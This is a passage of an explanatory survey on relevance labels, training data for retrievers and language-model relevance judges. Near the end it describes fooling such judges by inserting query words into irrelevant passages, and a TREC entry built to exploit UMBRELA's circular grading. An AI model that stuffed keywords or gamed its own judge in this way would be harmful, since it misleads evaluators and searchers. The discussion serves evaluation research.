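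The new judges also wrote down what they thought each searcher wanted. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one judge imagined a patient's sibling wondering about the future. The other imagined someone who knew the medical terms and needed only the connection between the two conditions. Their grades agreed barely more than by chance. Both interpretations are sensible, but a four-grade label doesn't record which one a judge had in mind.

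The overall order held, but rerankers built on language models, or trained to imitate them, changed position the most and often fell. GPT-4o dropped significantly when it reordered results from BM25. Parry and colleagues attribute that drop mostly to the model's sensitivity to the order in which it receives passages, so it isn't clear evidence that the model had learned the original assessors' preferences.

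Parry and colleagues also treated the new judges as search systems, ranking passages by the judges' average grades and scoring those rankings against the official labels. The judges' rankings got an nDCG of 0.81 over the top ten results, and the best rerankers of the time got 0.78 to 0.80. The researchers suggest that a system scoring above roughly 0.81 may be fitting one set of opinions instead of getting better at search. Either would raise its place on a leaderboard, so the leaderboard alone can't show which has happened.

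### Do better scores help people search?

Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000), in *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, tested whether a system with better scores helps people do a task. On topics from earlier years, a formula from the same family as BM25 raised average precision by 81% over a simpler one. Average precision is higher when a system ranks relevant documents earlier. They then had 12 librarians and 12 graduate students search newspaper articles on six new topics, with 20 minutes per topic. The searchers had to find as many different answers as possible, such as countries that import Cuban sugar.

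Searchers found 33% of the known answers with the simpler formula and 39% with the better one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.226), and all of it came from the sugar topic. This became a standard example of laboratory gains that do not help users.

This result is weaker evidence than it sounds. When Hersh and colleagues scored both formulas on the six new topics, the advantage in average precision had shrunk to 17.6%, and the searchers' gain was 18.2%. The labels therefore predicted the average benefit almost exactly, but the study was too small to distinguish a benefit of that size from zero. The match was poor on individual topics, however. On declining birth rates, the better formula more than quadrupled average precision, but the searchers did not benefit.

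Andrew Turpin and Falk Scholer (2006) controlled the quality of the results more tightly by building artificial result lists with average precision from 55% to 95%, which they gave to 30 people searching on 50 topics. The quality of the list had no significant relation to how quickly people found one relevant document, and only a weak relation to how many they found in five minutes. For the first task, one good result near the top is enough, so the results further down hardly matter. Scholer and Turpin later reported in *Metric and Relevance Mismatch in Retrieval Evaluation* that measures based only on the first result do predict how well people search.

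People also work around bad systems. In a 2008 experiment by Catherine Smith and Paul Kantor, 36 people each searched on 12 topics, some of them using a search engine whose results secretly began at rank 300. The people with this degraded version were about as successful as those with the normal one, apparently because they issued more queries. If an experiment measures only success, this extra effort can hide the difference between a good system and a bad one.

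Other studies did find a connection between an engine's average precision and how well people search with it. In *The Good and the Bad System*, Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues had 56 students search on 56 topics. For each topic they picked the best and the worst of three search engines by average precision. The better engines averaged 0.20 and the worse ones 0.05. In seven minutes the students saved 3.4 relevant documents with the better engine and 2.2 with the worse one. With the better engine they also issued fewer queries and were more satisfied. For the quarter of topics where the engines were closest, the difference in saved documents was not significant.

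One problem is that the study counted a saved document only if TREC's assessors had labelled it relevant, and the students had read the assessors' description and narrative before they searched. The study is good evidence that a better engine helps people find what an assessor wants, but weaker evidence that it helps people find what they want themselves.

To avoid the problem of people compensating, Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010) asked for a direct choice in *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?*. They showed 296 paid online workers two lists of results side by side, described an information need for them to imagine having, and asked which list was better. The lists came from 19 TREC entries and covered 30 topics.

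| Comparison | Workers preferred the list with the higher score | Workers preferred the other list |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, scored by nDCG | 65% | 27% |
| One list had no relevant result in its top ten | 72% | 20% |
| Both lists had relevant results, scored by nDCG | 58% | 34% |
| Both lists had relevant results, scored by number of relevant results in the top ten | 49% | 42% |

The rest rated the lists equal. The labels were good at identifying a list with no relevant results. When both lists had some, counting them predicted people's preferences at close to chance. Among the comments that stated a preference, the most common reason was that the results were on topic (about a quarter), but some people wanted a particular website, and others objected to advertisements or dubious sources. A yes-or-no label for topic doesn't capture these other reasons. Sanderson and colleagues also warn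 that people who prefer a list won't necessarily succeed with it.

### Asking about usefulness instead

If topical labels predict people's experience only roughly, assessors could judge usefulness instead. Mao and colleagues (2016), in *When does Relevance Mean Usefulness and User Satisfaction in Web Search?*, collected relevance labels from outside assessors, and usefulness and satisfaction ratings from the searchers themselves. Relevance and usefulness labels differed, and a measure based on usefulness followed satisfaction more closely. Outside assessors could also label usefulness when given more information about the search. An agent's developer can therefore better approximate users' judgments without recruiting users to grade passages, provided the assessors see more than the sub-query.

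Jiang, He and colleagues point out in *Understanding Ephemeral State of Relevance* that this comparison changed both the question and the person answering it. In their own study, the same people answered every question. Twenty-eight students searched for ten minutes on each of four assigned tasks and opened 736 results in total. After each result, they rated how much useful information it had given them. After the session, they rated every result twice more, once for topical relevance in TREC's wording and once for usefulness to the task.

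Usefulness ratings matched the students' experience of the search more closely than topical relevance ratings did, even though the same person gave both. Ratings made during the search added little to usefulness ratings made afterwards. The ratings made during the search correlated strongly with novelty (0.70), as one would expect from theories that define relevance as a change in what a person knows. Jiang and colleagues think these ratings are less reliable because searchers in a hurry may misjudge credibility.

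Ten minutes is too short to show whether needs drift over a longer project, but Saracevic reviews studies that followed people for longer. In one of them, Steve Smithson had 22 graduate students judge documents at the start and end of a semester-long report. Of the documents they called relevant at the start, 82% were still relevant to them at the end, but they cited only 12%, so the early judgments were a poor guide to what they would use.

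### What changes when a machine reads the results

For human searchers, the evidence supports using fixed labels to detect large differences between systems, especially to catch a system that finds nothing, but it gives much less reason to trust small differences. This is partly because people skim titles, open what looks promising and ignore the rest, so they lose a second or two on an irrelevant result.

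A reader model has no such filter, so every retrieved passage can affect its answer. A person who notices the date on the outdated gym policy will close the page. A model may also detect the date, but the old fee is already in its input. Measures that discount lower-ranked results to account for human impatience are also much less justified when the model reads all five passages.

Agents, like human searchers, search again. The people in Smith and Kantor's study made up for a bad system by searching more, but GPT-5's extra searches on BrowseComp-Plus did not make up for a weaker retriever.

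Like the librarians in the Cuban sugar search, an agent works from somebody else's written request and cannot consult facts that the request left out. A real user knows those facts when reading each result, and can see that the relocation clause matters without having mentioned the move. Most of the experiments assigned people their topics, so they probably understate how much an assessor's label can differ from the judgment of a person with their own problem.

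The stable rankings do not automatically carry over to agents either. They held because human assessors' disagreements mostly cancelled out across systems. A reader model may differ from those assessors in a consistent direction, for example by gaining nothing from passages whose information it could supply without them. Such differences add up over many queries, so the retriever ranked first using human labels could be the wrong one for the agent.

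## Audits of the data that train retrievers

Developers use relevance labels to train retrievers as well as to compare them. An audit of training data traces each label back to who wrote the query, who picked the passages an annotator saw, and who decided that one of them was relevant. These choices matter because the ideal result of the usual training method depends only on how often each passage served as a good or a bad example.

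### What contrastive training learns

Most bi-encoders learn by contrastive training. Each training example consists of a query, a positive (a passage labelled relevant) and several negatives (passages that training treats as irrelevant). The model gives each passage d a score s(q, d) for the query q, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability that passage i is the positive = exp(s(q, dᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(q, dⱼ))

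Training adjusts the model to raise this probability for the real positive. The usual loss function, InfoNCE, is the negative logarithm of that probability. In *Gemini Embedding 2*, Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026) still used a version of it to train Google's embedding model, a network that produces vectors for a bi-encoder. The negatives for each query are the positives of the other queries in its batch, sometimes with a hard negative, a passage that is easy to mistake for a positive.

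To find the ideal score, suppose that the positives for q come from a distribution p(d|q) and the negatives from p_n(d). So p(d|q) is the share of the query's positive labels that go to passage d, and p_n(d) is how often d serves as a negative. Now shuffle one positive together with some negatives. If passage i is the positive, the chance of drawing this set is p(dᵢ|q) times the p_n of every other passage. Dividing that product by the p_n of all the passages, and doing the same for each candidate, gives

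P(passage i is the positive) = [p(dᵢ|q) / p_n(dᵢ)] / Σⱼ [p(dⱼ|q) / p_n(dⱼ)]

No model can predict the positive better than this on average. The model's own formula gives the same probabilities when

s(q, d) = log[p(d|q) / p_n(d)] + c(q)

The derivation goes back to *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which introduced InfoNCE. The result is the same for any number of negatives. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) writes out the term c(q), which can be any number that depends only on the query, because it cancels when the model compares passages. A score can therefore only be compared with the scores of other passages for the same query, so an agent can't conclude from a high score alone that a passage is relevant.

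Usefulness does not appear in the formula, so it can affect the score only through the labels. Suppose two pages, an FAQ and a contract, state the gym's relocation waiver equally clearly. Annotators mark the FAQ as the positive three times as often, perhaps because they saw it first, and both pages serve as negatives equally often. The ideal scores then differ by log 3, about 1.1. Between these two pages alone, the model would give the FAQ a 75% chance of being the positive. More labels of the same kind would only make the model's estimate of that gap more precise.

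The choice of negatives matters too. If two pages had equally many positive labels but one served as a negative twice as often, that page's score would be lower by log 2, or about 0.7. Random negatives are usually too easy to tell from the positive, so developers add hard ones, often from BM25's results. *Boosted Dense Retriever* (2021) points out that these are at least on topic. When every candidate is on topic, the model has to learn what else made the annotators choose the positive, so their choices have more influence.

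Rerankers that answer "yes" or "no" learn much the same thing. With a fixed number of negatives per positive, the ideal log odds of "yes" equal the same ratio plus a constant.

### Who assigned the labels

Microsoft built MS MARCO to test reading comprehension, and its relevance labels are a by-product. To build it, Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) sampled about a million questions from Bing's search logs. Bing retrieved documents for each question, and software extracted about ten passages from those documents. A crowdsourced editor saw the passages in ranked order, wrote an answer using only what they contained, and marked the passages they used, which became the relevance labels. Editors did not have to mark every passage that contained the answer, and Bajaj and colleagues call the labels incomplete.

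The queries came from real users, but Bing selected the passages that could get a label, and an editor who knew nothing about the user chose among them. One user asked "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada" (OSAP is Ontario's student aid programme). A relevant passage lists citizens, permanent residents and protected persons as eligible. The editor could see that this answers the question, but couldn't tell whether the user belonged to any of those groups.

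Bing also affects the negatives. According to *The tale of two MS MARCO* (2023), every passage is in the collection because Bing connected it with one of the queries. An editor who found the answer in the first passage had little reason to read the other nine, so the labels may favour whatever Bing ranked first.

For Natural Questions, annotators looked at a Wikipedia page from Google's search results and marked the text that answers the question. The full dataset has more than 300,000 questions, but the version that Karpukhin and colleagues made for retrieval keeps about 62,000 with short factual answers (Qu, Ding and colleagues, *RocketQA*, 2020). If the gym user had asked how much early cancellation costs, this labelling would make the passage with the price the positive example. The passage about the waiver would get no label, although it would save the user from paying the fee.

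Crowd workers, not users looking for information, wrote the questions in HotpotQA. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, showed the workers two Wikipedia paragraphs, asked for a question that needed both, and had them mark the sentences that determine the answer. One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple". The paragraphs are relevant because the worker wrote the question to need them. The most active workers wrote more than 70% of the 112,779 questions, so their idea of a good question strongly influences the dataset.

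Some training data have no annotators. In *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning*, Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021) trained a retriever called Contriever on pairs of random excerpts from the same document, one as the query and the other as the positive. Here p(d|q) is the chance that d comes from the same document as q, which depends on what writers chose to put in one document. The excerpts can overlap, and Izacard and colleagues note that this encourages exact word matching, as in BM25. Contriever had higher recall in the top 100 results than BM25 on 11 of the 15 datasets in BEIR, a collection of retrieval benchmarks. So coming from the same document is a fairly good substitute for much of what those benchmarks label relevant.

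Search companies have huge numbers of clicks, which come from people with real needs. *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (2021) likens MS MARCO's labels to click logs because both lack negative labels and often have only one positive per query. But people can click only on results they notice, and they notice the top ones more often, an effect called position bias.

Suppose a search engine shows two equally useful pages to 100 people. Ninety look at the page in first place, 30 look at the page in sixth, and half of those who look at a page click on it. The first page gets 45 clicks and the other gets 15, so contrastive training on these clicks would again teach a new retriever to score the first page log 3 higher, because the old engine ranked it higher.

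A counterfactual correction estimates how many clicks each page would have received if everyone had looked at it. It divides the page's clicks by the probability that a person looks at its position. The 45 clicks become 45/0.9 = 50, and the 15 become 15/0.3 = 50. Developers can estimate the probabilities by randomly swapping results for some users. The correction can't estimate clicks for a page that the engine never showed, and it doesn't remove clicks that a misleading title attracted.

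### Relevant passages without labels

MS MARCO has 8.8 million passages, but training queries average only 1.1 positives each. Any other passage can become a negative, even one that answers the question just as well (a false negative). Its p(d|q) is zero because it has no label, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the ideal model would rank a good answer at the very bottom.

Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, tested whether the labelled passages in MS MARCO are the best ones. They ran a BERT-based reranker on 6,980 queries, and its top passage was the labelled one for 1,868 of them. For the other 5,112, crowd workers compared the two passages and chose the one that "best answers the question". They chose the reranker's passage 58.6% of the time. A system that always put the labelled passage first would get a perfect score on the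 benchmark, but people would prefer the reranker's top passage more often.

The workers didn't know the users either. For the query "what is ladder move", the labelled passage is about career ladders, but the worker preferred one about an instruction in ladder logic, a programming language for industrial machines. The user could have wanted either passage.

Arabzadeh and colleagues then took 500 queries on which a dozen systems disagreed, had workers compare the systems' top passages with the officially labelled one, and used the passages they preferred as new labels. Under the new labels, always returning the officially labelled passage gave a mean reciprocal rank of 33.2, while the best system reached 58.3. This comparison favours the systems, because nearly all the candidate passages were the systems' own top results. But the order of the leading systems also changed, which matters to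 anyone choosing a retriever from the leaderboard.

Qu and colleagues read top-ranked, unlabeled passages for 100 MS MARCO questions and judged about 70% of them relevant. They then trained a bi-encoder in several ways to measure how such false negatives affect training.

| Negatives used in training | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| Positives of other queries | 33.3 |
| With unlabelled top results added as hard negatives | 26.0 |
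| With hard negatives added after a cross-encoder removed likely false negatives | 36.4 |

The cross-encoder was trained on MS MARCO's labels, so it could find passages that resembled those labeled relevant to other queries, but it added no new human judgment.

False negatives don't always do this much damage. In *Condenser* (2021), unfiltered hard negatives improved both the paper's retriever and an ordinary BERT bi-encoder. The suggested explanation is that a better retriever had selected the negatives.

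In *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to repair a training collection of 1.6 million queries from 15 datasets. Dropping eight of the datasets raised a small bi-encoder's average nDCG on BEIR from 0.519 to 0.529. In the other seven, they used GPT-4o-mini to look for false negatives among the hard negatives and the stronger GPT-4o to recheck the flagged queries, which cost about $3,300 in total.

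GPT-4o found at least one false negative for 326,301 of 485,823 MS MARCO queries, or 67% (the paper's text gives 56%, which doesn't match its counts). The share was 33% for Natural Questions and 6% for HotpotQA. These figures don't allow a clean comparison of labelling methods, because Natural Questions had about four times as many hard negatives per query as MS MARCO. But HotpotQA's low share makes sense, since few other passages will fit a question written around two particular paragraphs.

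Relabeling the false negatives as positives raised the small bi-encoder's average on BEIR from 0.508 to 0.515. On the seven BEIR datasets with no counterpart in the training data, its average rose from 0.425 to 0.445. A reranker improved from 0.575 to 0.583. Discarding every query that had a false negative slightly lowered the bi-encoder's BEIR average, from 0.508 to 0.506.

The repair also replaces one judge of relevance with another, GPT-4o. Three people checked 670 pairs, and GPT-4o's agreement with them was 0.39 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a question about whether Latin Mass Magazine or Saveur is a food magazine, GPT-4o accepted articles about two other food magazines, which are on topic but don't answer the question.

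The number of false negatives an audit finds depends on the model used to label the passages. In *ARHN* (2026), Qwen3-8B relabeled an average of 3.1 negatives per query as positives, while the larger Qwen3-32B relabeled only 1.6. The smaller model probably relabeled more because it made more mistakes, such as labeling partly relevant passages as positives. A retriever trained on its labels would learn those mistakes.

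### Training data written by language models

Many developers now have language models write the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used Qwen3 language models to generate text for training their embedding models and rerankers. For *Bekko Embedding* (2026), a small model based on Qwen3 wrote queries for about 120 million pairs, in seven types that included keywords, questions, titles and summaries. The hard negatives came from BM25 and an earlier version of Bekko.

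The formula for the ideal score shows what a retriever learns from such pairs. Suppose the developer picks passages at random, has a language model write a query for each, and uses the other passages in the batch as negatives. Bayes' rule gives

p(d|q) / p_n(d) = p(q|d) / p(q)

where p(q|d) is the probability that the language model writes query q when it sees passage d. Since p(q) depends only on the query, the ideal retriever ranks passages by p(q|d). In other words, it ranks them by how likely the language model would be to write this query for each one.

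Suppose the model would write "gym cancellation policy" for one in 20 general policy pages but only one in 1,000 relocation clauses. The policy page's score is then higher by log 50, or about 3.9. For the relocation clause, the model would be more likely to write something like "gym fee when moving abroad", which the agent in the example never sent.

Developers can change which notion of relevance a retriever learns by filtering its training pairs. *PIXELRAG* (2026) describes a retriever that searches screenshots of web pages, with a language model as the only annotator. The model writes a query from part of a page, and the pair stays in the training data only if the model can answer the query from that part alone. The hard negatives are similar pages from which the model can't answer the query. So a page counts as relevant if the language model can use it to answer a question that the model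 wrote.

Language models can also write passages to fit a definition of relevance. Most of the 370,000 training examples for *GEM* (2026) come from an older dataset, Promptriever, in which many queries spell out what would make a document relevant. GPT-4 wrote positives and hard negatives based on these criteria. A query's criteria could mention that the person is moving abroad, so this data could teach a retriever to use such details when the query includes them. However, the data reflects GPT-4's judgment of what meets the criteria.

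Training data still include human data. The training data for IBM's *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* (2026) combine public datasets with queries that the language model gpt-oss-120b wrote for scientific papers and for posts on programming and mathematics forums. GEM's training data include short queries from MS MARCO.

Synthetic data don't always work better than real data. *Don't Retrieve, Generate* compared hard negatives written by four language models with ones retrieved from a collection, and training on the written ones gave worse results across ten BEIR datasets. A survey, *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), cites work from 2025 that advises against synthetic data for narrow subjects unless real data are very scarce. It also describes attempts to make queries more varied by having the language model play different users, though the queries still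 reflect the model's portrayal of those users.

The table compares who made the main choices in each type of data.

| Training data | Who wrote the query | Where the candidates came from | What made a passage positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | A Bing user | Bing's results | An editor used it to write an answer |
| Natural Questions | A Google user | A Wikipedia page from Google's results | An annotator marked the answer in it |
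| HotpotQA | A crowd worker | Paragraphs chosen by the researchers' software | The worker built the question around it |
| Contriever | Nobody; the query is a random excerpt | Web pages and Wikipedia | It came from the same document |
| Click logs | A search engine's user | The engine's results | The user clicked on it |
| PixelRAG | A language model | Screenshots of web pages | The model could answer its own query from it |

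Benchmarks influence training too, even when none of their labels are in the training data. Shanbhogue and colleagues adjusted the batch size for each task to improve results on the matching evaluations. Thakur and colleagues used BEIR scores to decide which datasets to drop. In *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (2026), the SYNTRA pipeline generates training data to adapt a model to each task separately, and the measure of success is nDCG on benchmarks. If a benchmark's labels reward matching the topic, developers will tend to keep the data and settings that teach models to match topics.

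### How closely models follow their labels

The formula for the ideal score assumes unlimited data for every query. A real retriever is trained on most queries once or never, so it has to generalize from similar examples to rank passages for a new one. This can correct mistakes in the labels. The system Arabzadeh and colleagues tested was trained on MS MARCO, but when its top passage differed from the labelled one, people still tended to prefer the system's choice. Individual editors' oversights mostly average out, as the TREC assessors' disagreements did, but habits that most editors share remain in what the retriever learns.

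Labels can also be useful for a purpose they don't quite fit. To label whole documents, the organizers of the TREC 2020 deep learning track assumed that a document was relevant if one of its passages had a positive label. They had collected the documents and passages at different times, so some texts no longer matched. Training on these labels still seemed to improve models' results, as judged by NIST's assessors.

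It is hard to predict from the labels alone how changing them will affect a model. After GPT-4o repaired the labels, the small bi-encoder's nDCG rose from 0.442 to 0.497 on Robust04, a test on news articles, but fell from 0.391 to 0.367 on Climate-FEVER, a test on claims about climate change. An audit can establish that MS MARCO's editors didn't know why a Bing user was asking, but not how a retriever trained on their labels will rank passages for a new query.

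## Comparisons of language models with human relevance judges

Language models now assign many of the relevance labels that people used to assign. According to *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025), Microsoft has used them for Bing since late 2022, alongside expert human labellers, and retrains parts of the search engine on the labels. A retriever trained on a language model's labels learns that model's idea of relevance, so it matters how close that idea is to a person's.

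### How UMBRELA grades a passage

Microsoft published its method but no software, so Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, built an open version that runs on GPT-4o. The prompt contains a query, a passage and a scale of four grades:

- 0: the passage has nothing to do with the query
- 1: it seems related but doesn't answer the query
- 2: it has some answer, perhaps an unclear one or one buried in other material
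- 3: it is all about the query and has the exact answer

A further instruction ties the grades to topic. Grade 3, for instance, is for a passage that "only and entirely refers to the topic". The prompt then instructs the model to consider the intent behind the search, measure how well the passage matches "a likely intent of the query", measure how trustworthy the passage is, and weigh these to decide on one grade. The model has to output the grade without any reasoning, so nobody can check which intent it used.

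The prompt has no information about the searcher, such as their task, circumstances or prior knowledge. For "gym cancellation policy", GPT-4o has the same information as the annotator who saw only the sub-query. It would probably give the general policy page a 3 and the relocation clause a 1 or a 2.

The prompt in Microsoft's method can include a description and a narrative of what the searcher wants, like those in the TREC topics of the 1990s, but Balog and colleagues note that the TREC Deep Learning queries come without them. An agent's developer could put the user's original message in that part of the prompt.

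The wording of a prompt can also determine whose judgments the model imitates. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first comparisons of language models with TREC's assessors, using GPT-3.5 and a chatbot called YouChat. Their prompt began by telling the model it was "an expert assessor making TREC relevance judgments". A model that follows this instruction well will grade as an assessor would, even if the user would disagree.

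### Agreement on single labels and on rankings

The UMBRELA paper compares GPT-4o's grades with those of NIST's assessors on TREC Deep Learning data from 2019 to 2023. Cohen's kappa was between 0.31 and 0.37 on the four grades (0 to 3), and between 0.42 and 0.50 after merging them into "relevant" and "not relevant". GPT-4o matched about 75% of the assessors' 0s but only about 30% of their 2s. The system rankings produced by the two sets of grades agreed much better, with Kendall's tau between 0.87 and 0.94, so roughly 3 to 6 in 100 pairs of systems switched places.

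Some of the disagreements look like mistakes by the assessors. For the query "what is the daily life of thai people", an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about the stripes on the Thai flag, which GPT-4o graded 0.

GPT-4o may have seen some of these labels in training, since they were already public. The RAG track at TREC 2024 largely avoided this problem by using 301 new queries from Bing's logs. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) compared UMBRELA with NIST's assessors on 77 sets of search results from 19 teams. For 27 queries, the assessors worked in the usual way and never saw UMBRELA's grades. Tau was 0.890 for nDCG over the top 20 results. When calculated separately for each query, it averaged only 0.553, so about 22 in 100 pairs of result sets were ranked in opposite orders. Much of the disagreement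 cancels out over many queries, as it does between human assessors.

UMBRELA was also more lenient than the assessors. On average, it graded 108 passages per query as 0, while the assessors graded 172 as 0. For a query about how to dispose of electronic devices, it gave the top grade to a document about recycling batteries and light bulbs, but the assessor marked that document as irrelevant. Assessors made strange decisions too, such as giving the top grade to a document about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage for a question about cancer rates "on the east coast".

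No second person labelled these queries, so we can't tell from this study whether UMBRELA's labels differ from an assessor's more than another assessor's would. On other collections, Parry and colleagues found a tau of 0.897 between human assessors, and Voorhees found 0.938.

LLMJudge is the largest comparison of different methods. In *Judging the Judges*, Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) collected 42 sets of labels from eight teams, all for the same 4,423 query-passage pairs from TREC Deep Learning 2023. Kappa on the four grades ranged from 0.06 to 0.29, and tau from 0.83 to 0.95. The table shows four of the 42 sets.

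| Source of the labels | Kappa | Tau | Passages given the top grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's assessors | – | – | 377 |
| UMBRELA with GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.90 | 249 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on earlier TREC labels | 0.18 | 0.95 | 17 |
| Llama 3 8B with a prompt based on Microsoft's | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0 |
| A method that checks passages for key facts | 0.06 | 0.87 | 359 |

The fine-tuned Llama had the best tau of all 42 sets of labels, but it gave the top grade to 17 passages, while people gave it to 377. Another set contained no top grades and still ranked the systems almost as people did. Strict grading, by a model or a person, is fine for a developer who only wants to compare retrievers. Kappa, which was lower, matters more to a developer who wants training data, because they will use the labels themselves.

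The choice of model also matters. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) reran UMBRELA's prompt unchanged on other models. On the TREC Deep Learning 2020 data, tau was 0.911 with Llama 3.3 70B but only 0.717 with the much smaller FLAN-T5-large. These models are all old now, and newer ones probably make fewer obvious mistakes.

### Why agreement weakens among the best systems

Tau weights every pair of systems equally, and most pairs are easy to order because one system is clearly better. Sixty systems form 1,770 pairs, of which only 190 are between two of the top 20. If a judge orders the top 20 at random and gets everything else right, it will get about 95 pairs wrong and have a tau of 0.89, the same as UMBRELA's at TREC 2024. A tau of 0.89 therefore doesn't show that a judge can tell which of the top systems is best, and that is usually what researchers with a new retriever want to know.

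Balog and colleagues tested whether language models can detect smaller differences between rankings. They took BM25's top 100 results for the TREC Deep Learning queries of 2019 and 2020 and sorted them by the assessors' own labels. They then made five worse versions by swapping good passages with bad ones. According to the assessors' labels, all 15 pairs among these six rankings differed significantly. Gemini 1.5 Pro, using UMBRELA's prompt, put three of the 15 pairs in the wrong order on the 2019 queries and one on the 2020 queries.

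None of those six rankings came from a language model. Many of the best real systems use one, which creates a further problem when the judge is a similar model.

### Language models that judge their own rankings

Circular evaluation means scoring a system with the same judgments that the system used to produce its results. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) measured its effect on scores in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. They reranked the results of each of the top 60 systems from the TREC 2024 RAG track by UMBRELA's grades, using the system's original scores to break ties. They then scored the new rankings with UMBRELA's grades and, separately, with the human assessors' grades.

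Twelve of the reranked systems had an nDCG above 0.95 when scored with UMBRELA's judgments, but between 0.68 and 0.72 when scored with those of the human assessors.

The high scores follow from the set-up. If a system sorts its results by the grades that will later score them, their order is perfect by definition, and it can lose points only for good passages that it never retrieved. The scores also became worse at telling systems apart:

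| Systems | Tau between UMBRELA and assessors | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60, as submitted | 0.84 | 8% |
| Top 60, reranked with UMBRELA | 0.63 | 18% |
| Top 20, reranked with UMBRELA | 0.44 | 28% |

Reranking with UMBRELA improved the systems according to the assessors, so it makes a good reranker. The problem is using it as the judge too. Balog and colleagues report that Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz had already exploited this at the track with an entry built for the purpose, which ranked 5th according to UMBRELA but 28th according to the assessors.

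This is an extreme case, because the reranker and the judge used identical grades. In a more ordinary case, Balog and colleagues compared seven rerankers built on various language models with rankings sorted by assessors' labels, using Gemini as the judge. On the 2019 queries, the best of the label-sorted rankings had an nDCG of 0.892 according to the assessors and 0.864 according to Gemini 1.5 Pro. A reranker built on Gemini 1.5 Flash had 0.747 and 0.947, respectively. In both years, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored all seven rerankers above the ranking sorted by human labels. Across all 14 systems in the 2019 test, it put 42 of 91 pairs in the wrong order, barely better than chance.

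Balog and colleagues call this a bias towards rankers based on language models. I would put it a little more weakly, because sorting passages by an assessor's labels and then scoring them with the same labels is also circular.

On the same 2019 queries, the new human judges recruited by Parry and colleagues reached only 0.81 under the official labels, so a second person would also have marked down the "perfect" ranking. But rerankers built on language models often did worse under the new human judgments, while Gemini's judgments moved them up, so some bias in their favor is likely.

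The bias doesn't seem to come from writing style. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite a sample of 4,000 passages, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not grade the rewritten versions higher.

In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) used eight rerankers to judge relevance. Some of these rerankers output "true" or "false", which can serve directly as a label. For the others, a cut-off converts the score into a label. On two of five TREC collections, at least one reranker that output "true" or "false" agreed with the assessors at least as much as UMBRELA did.

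Each judge then scored all eight rerankers and tended to rank itself first and closely related models next. The 7B and 13B versions of the reranker RankLLaMA each ranked itself first and the other second. RankLLaMA and another family, monoT5, both gave low scores to Rank1, a family that writes out its reasoning before answering. All eight rerankers were trained on MS MARCO, so training on the same collection does not guarantee the same notion of relevance.

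### The dispute over replacing human assessors

The obvious argument for using language models as judges is that they save human labor. At the TREC 2024 RAG track, NIST's assessors judged 89 of the 301 queries, some with help from UMBRELA, a language-model judge. UMBRELA graded an average of 360 passages for each of the 301 queries, producing about 108,000 labels.

Language models can also grade passages that no assessor has seen. In the 2021 data used by Meng and colleagues, people had labelled only 71% to 78% of the passages in Rank1's top ten. The usual scoring counts the rest as irrelevant, so scores based on human labels may understate how well Rank1 performs.

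A model with fixed settings is consistent. One team in LLMJudge submitted the same method three times, and the three runs graded 1,115, 1,115 and 1,117 passages as 0. Changing the model, the prompt or the order of the passages can change the grades much more. As for accuracy, Balog and colleagues cite work by Marwah Alaofi and others in which large models agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other, at least on whether a passage is relevant at all.

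Ian Soboroff of NIST, a co-author of the TREC 2024 study, thinks researchers should not let language models write the labels. Dietz and colleagues quote his main objection, that the model becomes "a ceiling on performance". If a retriever finds a good passage that the model does not recognize as good, the retriever loses points for it.

Human labels also impose a ceiling, as the 0.81 above suggests. But a human assessor's oversights are unlikely to match those of any particular retriever, whereas a language model's may match those of every system built on a similar model. In that case, the oversights would put systems that work differently at a disadvantage.

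Clarke and Dietz make two further arguments, which Balog and colleagues and Meng and colleagues quote. First, they argue that grading passages with a language model is just another way of ranking them. The results of Meng and colleagues support this, since ordinary rerankers were decent judges. Second, they argue that only people can determine relevance in a way that reflects real-world usefulness. This is less convincing as a defence of hired assessors. At TREC 2024, the assessors picked queries that interested them from a list that other people had typed into Bing, so they too were guessing what the user wanted. Soboroff himself describes relevance as depending on the searcher's "entire cognitive state", which no assessor can see.

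Language models' relevance judgments can also be manipulated. Alaofi and colleagues found that most of the models they tested could be fooled to some degree by inserting the query's words at random places in an irrelevant passage. A shop selling home exercise equipment could easily do this to its own page.

One compromise is to have people check the model's grades. At TREC 2024, removing the passages that UMBRELA graded 0 cut the assessors' workload by about 40%. The average per-query tau was 0.616 when assessors graded the remaining passages without seeing UMBRELA's grades, and 0.718 when they saw them. The two groups had different queries, so the difference may have other causes, but it is consistent with a warning by Dietz and colleagues that people tend to go along with a model's answer once they have seen it. Such agreement is not independent evidence that the model is right.

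Dietz and colleagues recommend against using a judge when the system under test may include the same or a closely related procedure, and they want judges checked regularly against fresh human labels. Balog and colleagues suggest using language models to find promising systems, which people then evaluate. This seems sensible because, in the results so far, the models are good at spotting large differences between systems but much less reliable at comparing the top ones.

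### Grading by several criteria

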